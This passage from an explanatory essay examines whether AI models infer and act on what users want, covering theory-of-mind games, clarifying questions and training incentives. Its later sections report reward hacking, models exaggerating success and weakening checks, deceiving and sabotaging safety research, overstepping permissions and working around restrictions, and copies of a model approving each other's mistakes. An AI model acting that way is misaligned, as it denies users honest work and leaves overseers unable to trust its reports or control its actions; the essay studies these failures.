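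Models largely overcame this when they could reason in writing first, and the best were then nearly perfect in every part of the game. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wasted half a point telling its teammate about an orange she had seen. When it could reason first, it noticed that she had been in the room, so it passed.

The test in the last row of the table is the closest to an assistant deciding whether it understands a request. In the test's scenario, the model sees an apple go into a box, then leaves the room while others stay behind. It should ask its teammate whether the apple is still there. When models didn't write out their reasoning, none did this notably better than chance, and newer models were no better than older ones.

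The models seem to have overlooked the possibility that something had changed while they were outside. The scoring of this part is debatable, because a model that asks ends up with half a point, while one that passes gets a full point if the apple is still there. Passing is the better choice if the chance that nobody moved the apple is above 50%, which a reasonable player might believe. But this can't explain why models also did poorly when Ackerman simply asked whether they knew for certain what was in the box. Most of them also asked their teammate when the prompt reminded them that things can happen while they are outside, although the points were the same.

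### Predicting people and adapting to them

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what somebody will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that person. People who can predict what somebody will do can usually adapt to them too, so doing well on a prediction test is good evidence that a person can also adapt. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't safely make the same inference about language models.

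They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured adaptation by regret, the number of points a player misses compared with the best possible play:

regret = Σ (best possible points in the round − points the player got)

Against an opponent that always plays rock, always playing paper gives a regret of 0, and choosing at random gives an average of 1 per round. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicted its opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97 per round, about as bad as choosing at random. If it had played the move that beats the one it predicted, its regret would have been 0.05.

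A version trained to follow instructions predicted slightly less accurately (92.1%) but played slightly better, with a regret of 0.86. A newer model, Llama 3, still lost points when the researchers told it the opponent's next move.

Training in written reasoning changed the pattern. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted the opponent's moves correctly 64% of the time. It adapted well to opponents that never changed, but its regret rose to 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors against one that reacted to its moves. A model can therefore predict well without adapting well, or the reverse.

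These models are old, and GPT-5 did much better in a similar study. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 251 people in two games. In the first, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a computer program that learns from the employee's choices and takes into account how its own choices affect the employee. The employee does best by anticipating what the employer will do. Some models also played a version in which they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

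| Player | Average payoff per round | When predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, was not reliably different from people. The other three models did much better when they had to predict the employer's choice first, but not always because they predicted well. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Before they had to predict, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek had shirked in more than 95% of rounds, so predicting may have helped partly by getting them to vary their choices.

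The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it did better against the more sophisticated ones, while people did worse. DeepSeek did worse than people overall. The comparison favours the models somewhat, since they could see a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier moves and choose within three seconds.

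Sohail and colleagues collected the models' results between August and October 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do. They are good evidence that a language model can both describe somebody's behaviour and adapt to it. But the rules of a game specify what each player wants, so the model only has to predict how its opponent will pursue a known goal. An assistant often has to find out what the goal is.

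### Requests that leave something out

"Can you open the window?" is usually a request. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested whether GPT-4o mini could use what two people know to decide what such a remark means and how the listener should respond. In one version of their story, only the listener knows that the window handle is broken, so he should take the question as a request and explain that the window won't open. In another, both people know about the handle, and each knows that the other knows. The speaker then probably means the question literally and wants to find out whether the window opens despite the broken handle.

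In 200 simulations with indirect requests, threats, irony and similar remarks, GPT-4o mini chose the listener's next action from four options. It often chose actions that did not fit what the characters believed. However, the model was small even for 2024, and some of the expected answers are debatable. For example, someone who asks whether a window with a broken handle will open may well be hoping that the listener will try it.

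In ordinary use, the user's words are often clear but incomplete. Chenyang Yang and colleagues studied this in *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025). When they left a requirement out of a prompt, models still met it in 41.1% of cases. But prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording.

People ask when they are missing information. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Omar Shaikh and colleagues found in conversation records that models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Early problems also tended to predict later breakdowns. A model that misunderstood the user at the start usually did not discover this by itself.

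In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues tested how well models perform when a user gives the details of a task gradually. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the whole instruction at once. The models tended to guess the missing details, produce a full solution too early and then stick to it after the user had supplied different details. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the change in wording was not the main cause of the drop.

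A wrong guess can do more harm when the model is also changing files. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested coding agents on real software problems. They rewrote the problem descriptions to leave out important details, which a simulated user could supply if the agent asked. On these vague descriptions, agents that interacted with the user performed up to 74% better than agents working alone. The agents used the answers well, but they had difficulty telling vague descriptions from complete ones, so they did not reliably ask when they needed to.

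Ackerman found a similar pattern in his game, where models often did the right thing once they had the relevant information but failed to notice that they lacked it. But all four of these studies of incomplete requests used models from 2025 or earlier, and reasoning has improved a great deal since then, so it would be wrong to assume that current agents ask as rarely or guess as badly.

### When should an assistant ask?

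Asking about everything would be as unhelpful as asking about nothing. A simple rule is to ask when

(1 − p) · L > c

where p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, L is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of the question. Suppose the coding agent is 95% sure that the programmer wants the bug repaired, but it is possible that the three tests are obsolete and she wants them gone. A question takes her a minute to answer. If a wrong guess would cost her eight hours, the expected loss from guessing is 0.05 × 480 = 24 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the choice is between two names for a variable and she could change it in ten seconds, the agent should just pick one.

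To use this rule, an assistant has to estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be wrong and how much the mistake would matter to this user. Whether it then asks also depends on what its training rewarded.

### How feedback can reward guessing

When developers train a model on human preferences, raters often compare single replies. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A rater gives 1 point to a reply that fits what the user meant, 0 to one that doesn't, and 0.3 to a clarifying question, which is sensible but doesn't do any of the task. Guessing the likelier meaning scores 0.6 on average, twice as much as asking, so training makes the model guess.

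Now suppose the score depends on how the conversation ends. If the model asks what the user meant and then replies correctly, it earns 1 point minus 0.1 for the user's trouble, or 0.9. Guessing still earns 0.6. If the likelier meaning had a probability of 95%, guessing would earn 0.95, so the model should answer at once. Under this scoring, asking is better only when the likelier meaning has a probability below 90%.

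There is some evidence that ordinary preference training makes models less likely to ask clarifying questions or check that they have understood. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh and colleagues found this effect in models trained on the preference data of the time. The models wrote as if they and the user already agreed on what the user meant.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi judged each possible reply to an ambiguous question by simulating the user's response and the model's next answer, then assessing that answer. Models trained this way gave answers that better fitted what different users had meant, a 5% improvement on the study's measure over models trained by judging the first reply alone. They also got slightly better at deciding when a clarifying question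 was unnecessary.

Shirley Wu and colleagues applied the idea to longer tasks in *CollabLLM* (2025). They rewarded a model for the estimated effect of each reply on the rest of a simulated conversation, including whether users got what they wanted and how much effort it took. In a trial with 201 people, the resulting model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, so asking good questions can save time overall.

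Both methods depend on simulated users, which reply promptly and usually have a clear goal. A real programmer may be away, or may not have thought about the tests until the agent asks. If a coding agent learns from automatic tests and nobody in the training environment can answer its questions, asking cannot raise its reward, so training does not teach it when to ask.

### Work that a client would accept

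Real projects combine all these difficulties. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on paid projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

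This is a large improvement in a year, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from understanding clients better. An agent may know what a client wants and still be unable to draw it. Many of the failures in the first round involved damaged files, missing parts or amateurish work, and an agent could correct these without getting better at understanding a brief. The score would also rise if agents learned to check their work before handing it in.

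A successful project does show some understanding, since even excellent work fails if it isn't what the client asked for. But a client hiring a stranger has good reason to write a detailed brief and attach examples, whereas the programmer typed five words and expected the agent to know what she meant.

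## If a system knows what people want, will it act on it?

A language model could correctly work out what the programmer wants and still not do it. In the same way, a decorator may know that his client wants the damp treated, but paint over it because she pays him once the wall looks dry. Something in the model's training has to make it act on what it has understood.

### Knowing without caring

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, warned in a 2017 research agenda that a system could be intelligent enough to work out its makers' goals and still not pursue them. It gave the example that natural selection made sex pleasurable because this led to offspring, but people who learn this feel no duty to serve the process that shaped them and do not give up contraceptives.

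The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It might understand people extremely well, if only because they could switch it off, but it would have no interest in helping them. This example shows that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, but not how likely bad motives are, which depends on how people build and train the system.

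MIRI's researchers also thought it would be hard to specify what an AI should want. In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man wishes for his mother to get away from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. He didn't specify that she should land safely. A complete wish would have to cover her health and everything else he cares about. MIRI used the term "value identification" for the general task of finding a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is by human standards.

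### Did GPT-4 make alignment easier?

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had made value identification look much easier than MIRI had expected. GPT-4 generally followed the intention behind an instruction and gave reasonable answers about which outcomes were good or bad. Barnett thought people would soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model and trust its judgment about as much as an ordinary person's.

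Barnett said that MIRI had considered it hard both to specify what people value and to get a system to pursue it, so progress on specification should make MIRI more optimistic. He did not say that GPT-4 cared about people, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also grants that GPT-4 might conceivably predict human morality without caring about it.

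Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent system to predict human judgements well. In his view, the complexity of human wishes mattered because developers would have to get all of it into the system's preferences, a much harder task than getting it into the system's predictions.

If a model already contains a good description of human values, developers may only need to make a system use it. One participant imagined a program with an instruction to ask GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary of the dispute. Another objected that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which nobody would call progress on alignment. Others found this comparison unfair because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

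A more technical reply concerns how training selects a goal. Suppose several goals would earn equally good scores in training, and training favours goals that are simple to specify in terms of what the system already knows. As a rough formula,

P(goal) ∝ 2^(−K)

where K is the number of bits it takes to pick out the goal. Say "help people" takes 30 bits and "get high ratings" takes 25. The system is then 2^5 = 32 times as likely to end up seeking ratings. If a better understanding of people reduces both numbers by 10, the ratio is still 32. Understanding makes the right goal more likely only if it simplifies that goal more than its rivals. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure K for a goal in a real network, so the argument does not tell us which goal training will produce.

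Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thought Barnett's standard was too low. He argued that a model may answer ethical questions as well as a person, but a powerful system will search for outcomes that score highly, including some that only look good to the people judging them. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, since Yudkowsky's genie only had to know what the person making the wish would have said.

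Some participants asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicted people's preferences without sharing them. Vojta Kovarik took a middle position. He thought current models do care about people's preferences, and that the unsolved problem is to make powerful models care robustly, even in new situations and under much stronger pressure to succeed.

Barnett seems right that we have less reason to worry about a system that takes requests too literally, since models now often fill in what a request leaves out. But his argument does not show whether a model will do what people want when something else earns a higher score.

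### Toddlers help unasked

In children, the ability to read goals appears together with an inclination to help. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations with a man they had just met. In one, he dropped a marker and could not reach it. In another, he wanted to put magazines into a cabinet but bumped into its closed doors. Each situation also had a control version without a problem. For example, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose. Each infant saw five situations with a problem and five without.

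In six of the ten situations, infants performed the helpful action significantly more often when the man had a problem than when he didn't, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average, and in 84% of cases they helped within ten seconds, before he had looked at them or said anything. He never rewarded or praised them. An infant who helps like this has to understand what the man is trying to do and also want him to succeed.

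Later studies with larger samples found that many infants help, but far from all of them help every time. *Prevalence and characteristics of infants' prosocial helping* reports that more than 80% of 153 infants aged 12 months helped an experimenter retrieve objects that were out of reach. *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood* (Paz, Davidov and colleagues, 2023) tested 147 children in Israel at 18 months. When an experimenter dropped her pen, 52.5% returned it, and 72% helped with either the pen or a lost ball. Only 41% tried to comfort their mother or the experimenter when she pretended to be hurt, and 37% shared a snack. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that toddlers also help in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, though at varying rates. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence that infants prefer helpful characters.

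It is less clear why toddlers help. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* (2019) describes an experiment in which 101 children met two people at once, only one of whom needed help. Children of three and a half preferred to help the person in need, but children of one and a half did not. Toddlers may enjoy joining in with adults more than they care about what the adults need, though this would not explain why they mostly left the marker on the floor when the man had thrown it down. Parents may also encourage helping. *Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK* (Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and Holden, 2025) notes that researchers do not yet understand this influence well.

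A toddler who doesn't help may want to but not know how. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* discusses this explanation for differences between children. Similarly, the programmer can't tell from the missing tests alone whether the system didn't know how to help or wasn't trying to.

### Where would a model get its motive?

Learning to predict text does not give a model a comparable wish to help. Pretraining rewards it for predicting cruel replies as much as kind ones.

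Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, suggest that humans have an inborn drive to understand others and be understood by them. They say that ChatGPT may understand language but doesn't want to be understood strongly enough to invent a new one. They also simulated pairs of simple agents that moved around a circle and could sense contact. Agents rewarded only for curiosity did not come to prefer each other to other objects, but agents rewarded for mutual understanding, for example for influencing each other, did. These agents are far simpler than language models, but they illustrate how a system can learn to predict another agent without taking any special interest in it.

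Post-training therefore has to supply the motive. If Marks and colleagues are right about personas, it does this by selecting a helpful character from the many the model learned to imitate. But post-training usually rewards whatever scores well, and the score only approximates what people want.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a fairly harmless example. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be able to adopt a "nerdy" personality, so it trained the model using a program that scored its answers. The program happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins and gremlins. Several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them constantly, although nobody at OpenAI had wanted this.

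Training on other flawed scores produces worse habits. In 2025, Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in training were much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable worked better, though Rogero notes that researchers do not understand very well why. Perhaps a model that has permission to cheat is less likely to learn to disregard people.

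### Cheating when users ask for honest work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published direct evidence on motives in June 2025. It found leading models exploiting flaws in how tasks were scored, which researchers call reward hacking. When METR asked, the models said that this was not what the user wanted. METR also tried adding various instructions to the prompt. Rogero reproduces the results:

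| Instruction added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

If the cheating had come from a simple misunderstanding, asking for the intended method should have reduced it, but none of the instructions made much difference. The percentages are all multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts, and the increase to 95% could be chance. They also do not measure how often models cheat in everyday work.

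Newer models have continued to cheat. METR reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. In June, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of software problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known answers that Claude had found rather than worked out.

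Such behaviour also occurs in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and found that models often exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the records contained flagrant or highly consequential examples. Two of the studies Rogero cites found that more capable models generally cheat more, with exceptions for some developers' models, but another found that they cheat less.

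Some incidents have affected outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI agents had treated routine instructions as permission they had not been given. The same month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

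### Misreading or disregard?

An agent that oversteps its permissions may have misread its user or disregarded her. Only disregard would make it misaligned by Christiano's definition.

Misreading plausibly explains some cases. A benchmark has no real user, so a model might assume that the testers want a high score. Kunvar Thaman found that models wrote a rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, which suggests that they often treat an exploit as a legitimate solution. But a written rationale may be an excuse rather than a sincere mistake. An agent in real use may also overestimate how much freedom an instruction gives it, as a keen new employee might.

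When a model later admits that the user would have objected, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model disregarded the user's wishes. Asking the model about them hints that something was wrong, and it may not have considered them until then. In Ackerman's game, models often failed to act on what they could say about their teammate's beliefs, though a reminder in the prompt mostly fixed this. But in METR's tests, reminding the model of what the user wanted hardly helped.

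To tell whether an agent misread the user's wishes or disregarded them, researchers can vary the information the agent has about those wishes separately from what the scoring rewards.

| Change | Agent that misread the user | Agent that disregards the user |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly what the user wants | Stops cheating | Keeps cheating |
| Stop rewarding the cheat, without clarifying the user's wishes | Makes the same mistake | Stops cheating |

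*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* tested 36 infants aged 18 months. An adult either reached for an object or did not, and either offered a reward for it or did not. Infants who care about the adult's goal should help more when the adult reaches, while infants who care about the reward should help more when the adult offers one. Offering a reward made no difference to how much the infants helped.

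In July 2026, Axel Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published a comparable experiment on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They trained it to accept certain claims about what users, developers and the automatic grader preferred, then tested it when these preferences conflicted. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed. Because the researchers had told o3 what the people wanted, this is good evidence that one model disregarded their wishes.

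Other results suggest a mixture. On the impossible coding problems, a warning apparently stopped Claude Mythos Preview in nearly half of the cases where it would otherwise have cheated.

An agent might also cheat out of habit. If training has rewarded the same steps often enough, it may take them without considering the user or the score, so neither change in the table would stop it. To help identify such cases, researchers could use probes to check whether the model represented the user's objection before it acted, and causal interventions to check whether strengthening that representation would have changed what it did.

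### How good is good enough?

Suppose the programmer's agent is trying to help and misjudges what she wants in only 1% of its decisions. A large project might involve 200 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is

(1 − 0.01)^200 ≈ 0.13

or 13%, and it will make two on average. To have a 95% chance of making none, it could misjudge only about one decision in 3,900.

Human colleagues are not that reliable either. Offices can cope with their mistakes because people ask when they are unsure, keep copies of their files and correct each other. The same measures would make an imperfect agent much safer.

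Suppose the agent notices nine out of ten of its potential mistakes in time to ask about them. Suppose also that 190 of the 200 decisions are reversible, and that the programmer later finds and reverses nine out of ten mistakes among them.

| Safeguards | Calculation | Chance of no lasting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99^200 | 13% |
| The agent asks | 0.999^200 | 82% |
| The programmer corrects reversible mistakes | 0.99^10 × 0.999^190 | 75% |
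| Both | 0.999^10 × 0.9999^190 | 97% |

The questions take up some of her time. If the agent also asks about 5% of the decisions it would have got right, she will answer about 12 questions during the project. It could also ask about all ten irreversible decisions, however confident it is, if it can recognise them.

The calculation overestimates how well both safeguards work. An agent asks only if it recognises that it might be wrong, and the models in Ackerman's game were poor at noticing that they might have missed something. The programmer can correct a mistake only if she finds it, which is harder if the agent exaggerates its success. An agent that disregards what people want is more dangerous than one that makes the same number of honest mistakes, because an agent that mainly pursues its score may also undermine the checks on its work.

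The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, has proposed building systems that try to satisfy people's preferences while being uncertain about what they are. This uncertainty would give a system a reason to seek and accept correction. MIRI objects that this reason may disappear. Once a system believes it has learned everything people can teach it about their preferences, their protests no longer give it a reason to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI might ask which colour people prefer, because it is unsure, but it has no doubts about making paperclips.

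*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that what matters most is whether an AI rejects opportunities to go rogue. An AI that reliably did so would not need to share people's long-term aims or have especially human-like motives. The programmer could then tolerate an agent that misjudges her taste in variable names, as long as it never exceeds its permissions. This requirement is much narrower than sharing all her values, but the agent has to meet it in every dangerous situation it actually encounters. The incidents of 2026 suggest that current models do not yet do so.

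### Mistakes that every copy makes

An agent's mistakes may not be independent. If it misunderstands what a project is for, it could get dozens of decisions wrong for the same reason. The problem is worse when thousands of people use copies of one model.

Suppose 1,000 programmers each ask a different human colleague to make some failing tests pass, and each colleague has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding. About ten will misunderstand, and almost certainly fewer than 30. Now suppose the programmers all use the same model, which has a 1% chance of misunderstanding this kind of request. Then either all 1,000 requests are misunderstood or, far more likely, none are. The average number of misunderstandings is ten in both cases, but a thousand projects that fail at the same time are much harder to repair than ten.

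Shared errors also make reviews less useful. If an agent makes a mistake in one of every 100 decisions and a reviewer has an independent 1% chance of making the same mistake, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 decisions. If the reviewer is another copy of the model with the same blind spot, it may approve all of the agent's mistakes, leaving the error rate at one in 100. A model with human-level judgement, as in Barnett's argument, could be more dangerous than the people it replaces, because those people would make different mistakes and could catch each other's.

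Errors can also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI trained new models on some of the answers about goblins, which helped the habit spread. But many users are likely to notice a mistake that every copy makes, and the developer can correct all the copies with one update. That is an advantage over correcting a thousand people one at a time, provided users can still undo the damage.
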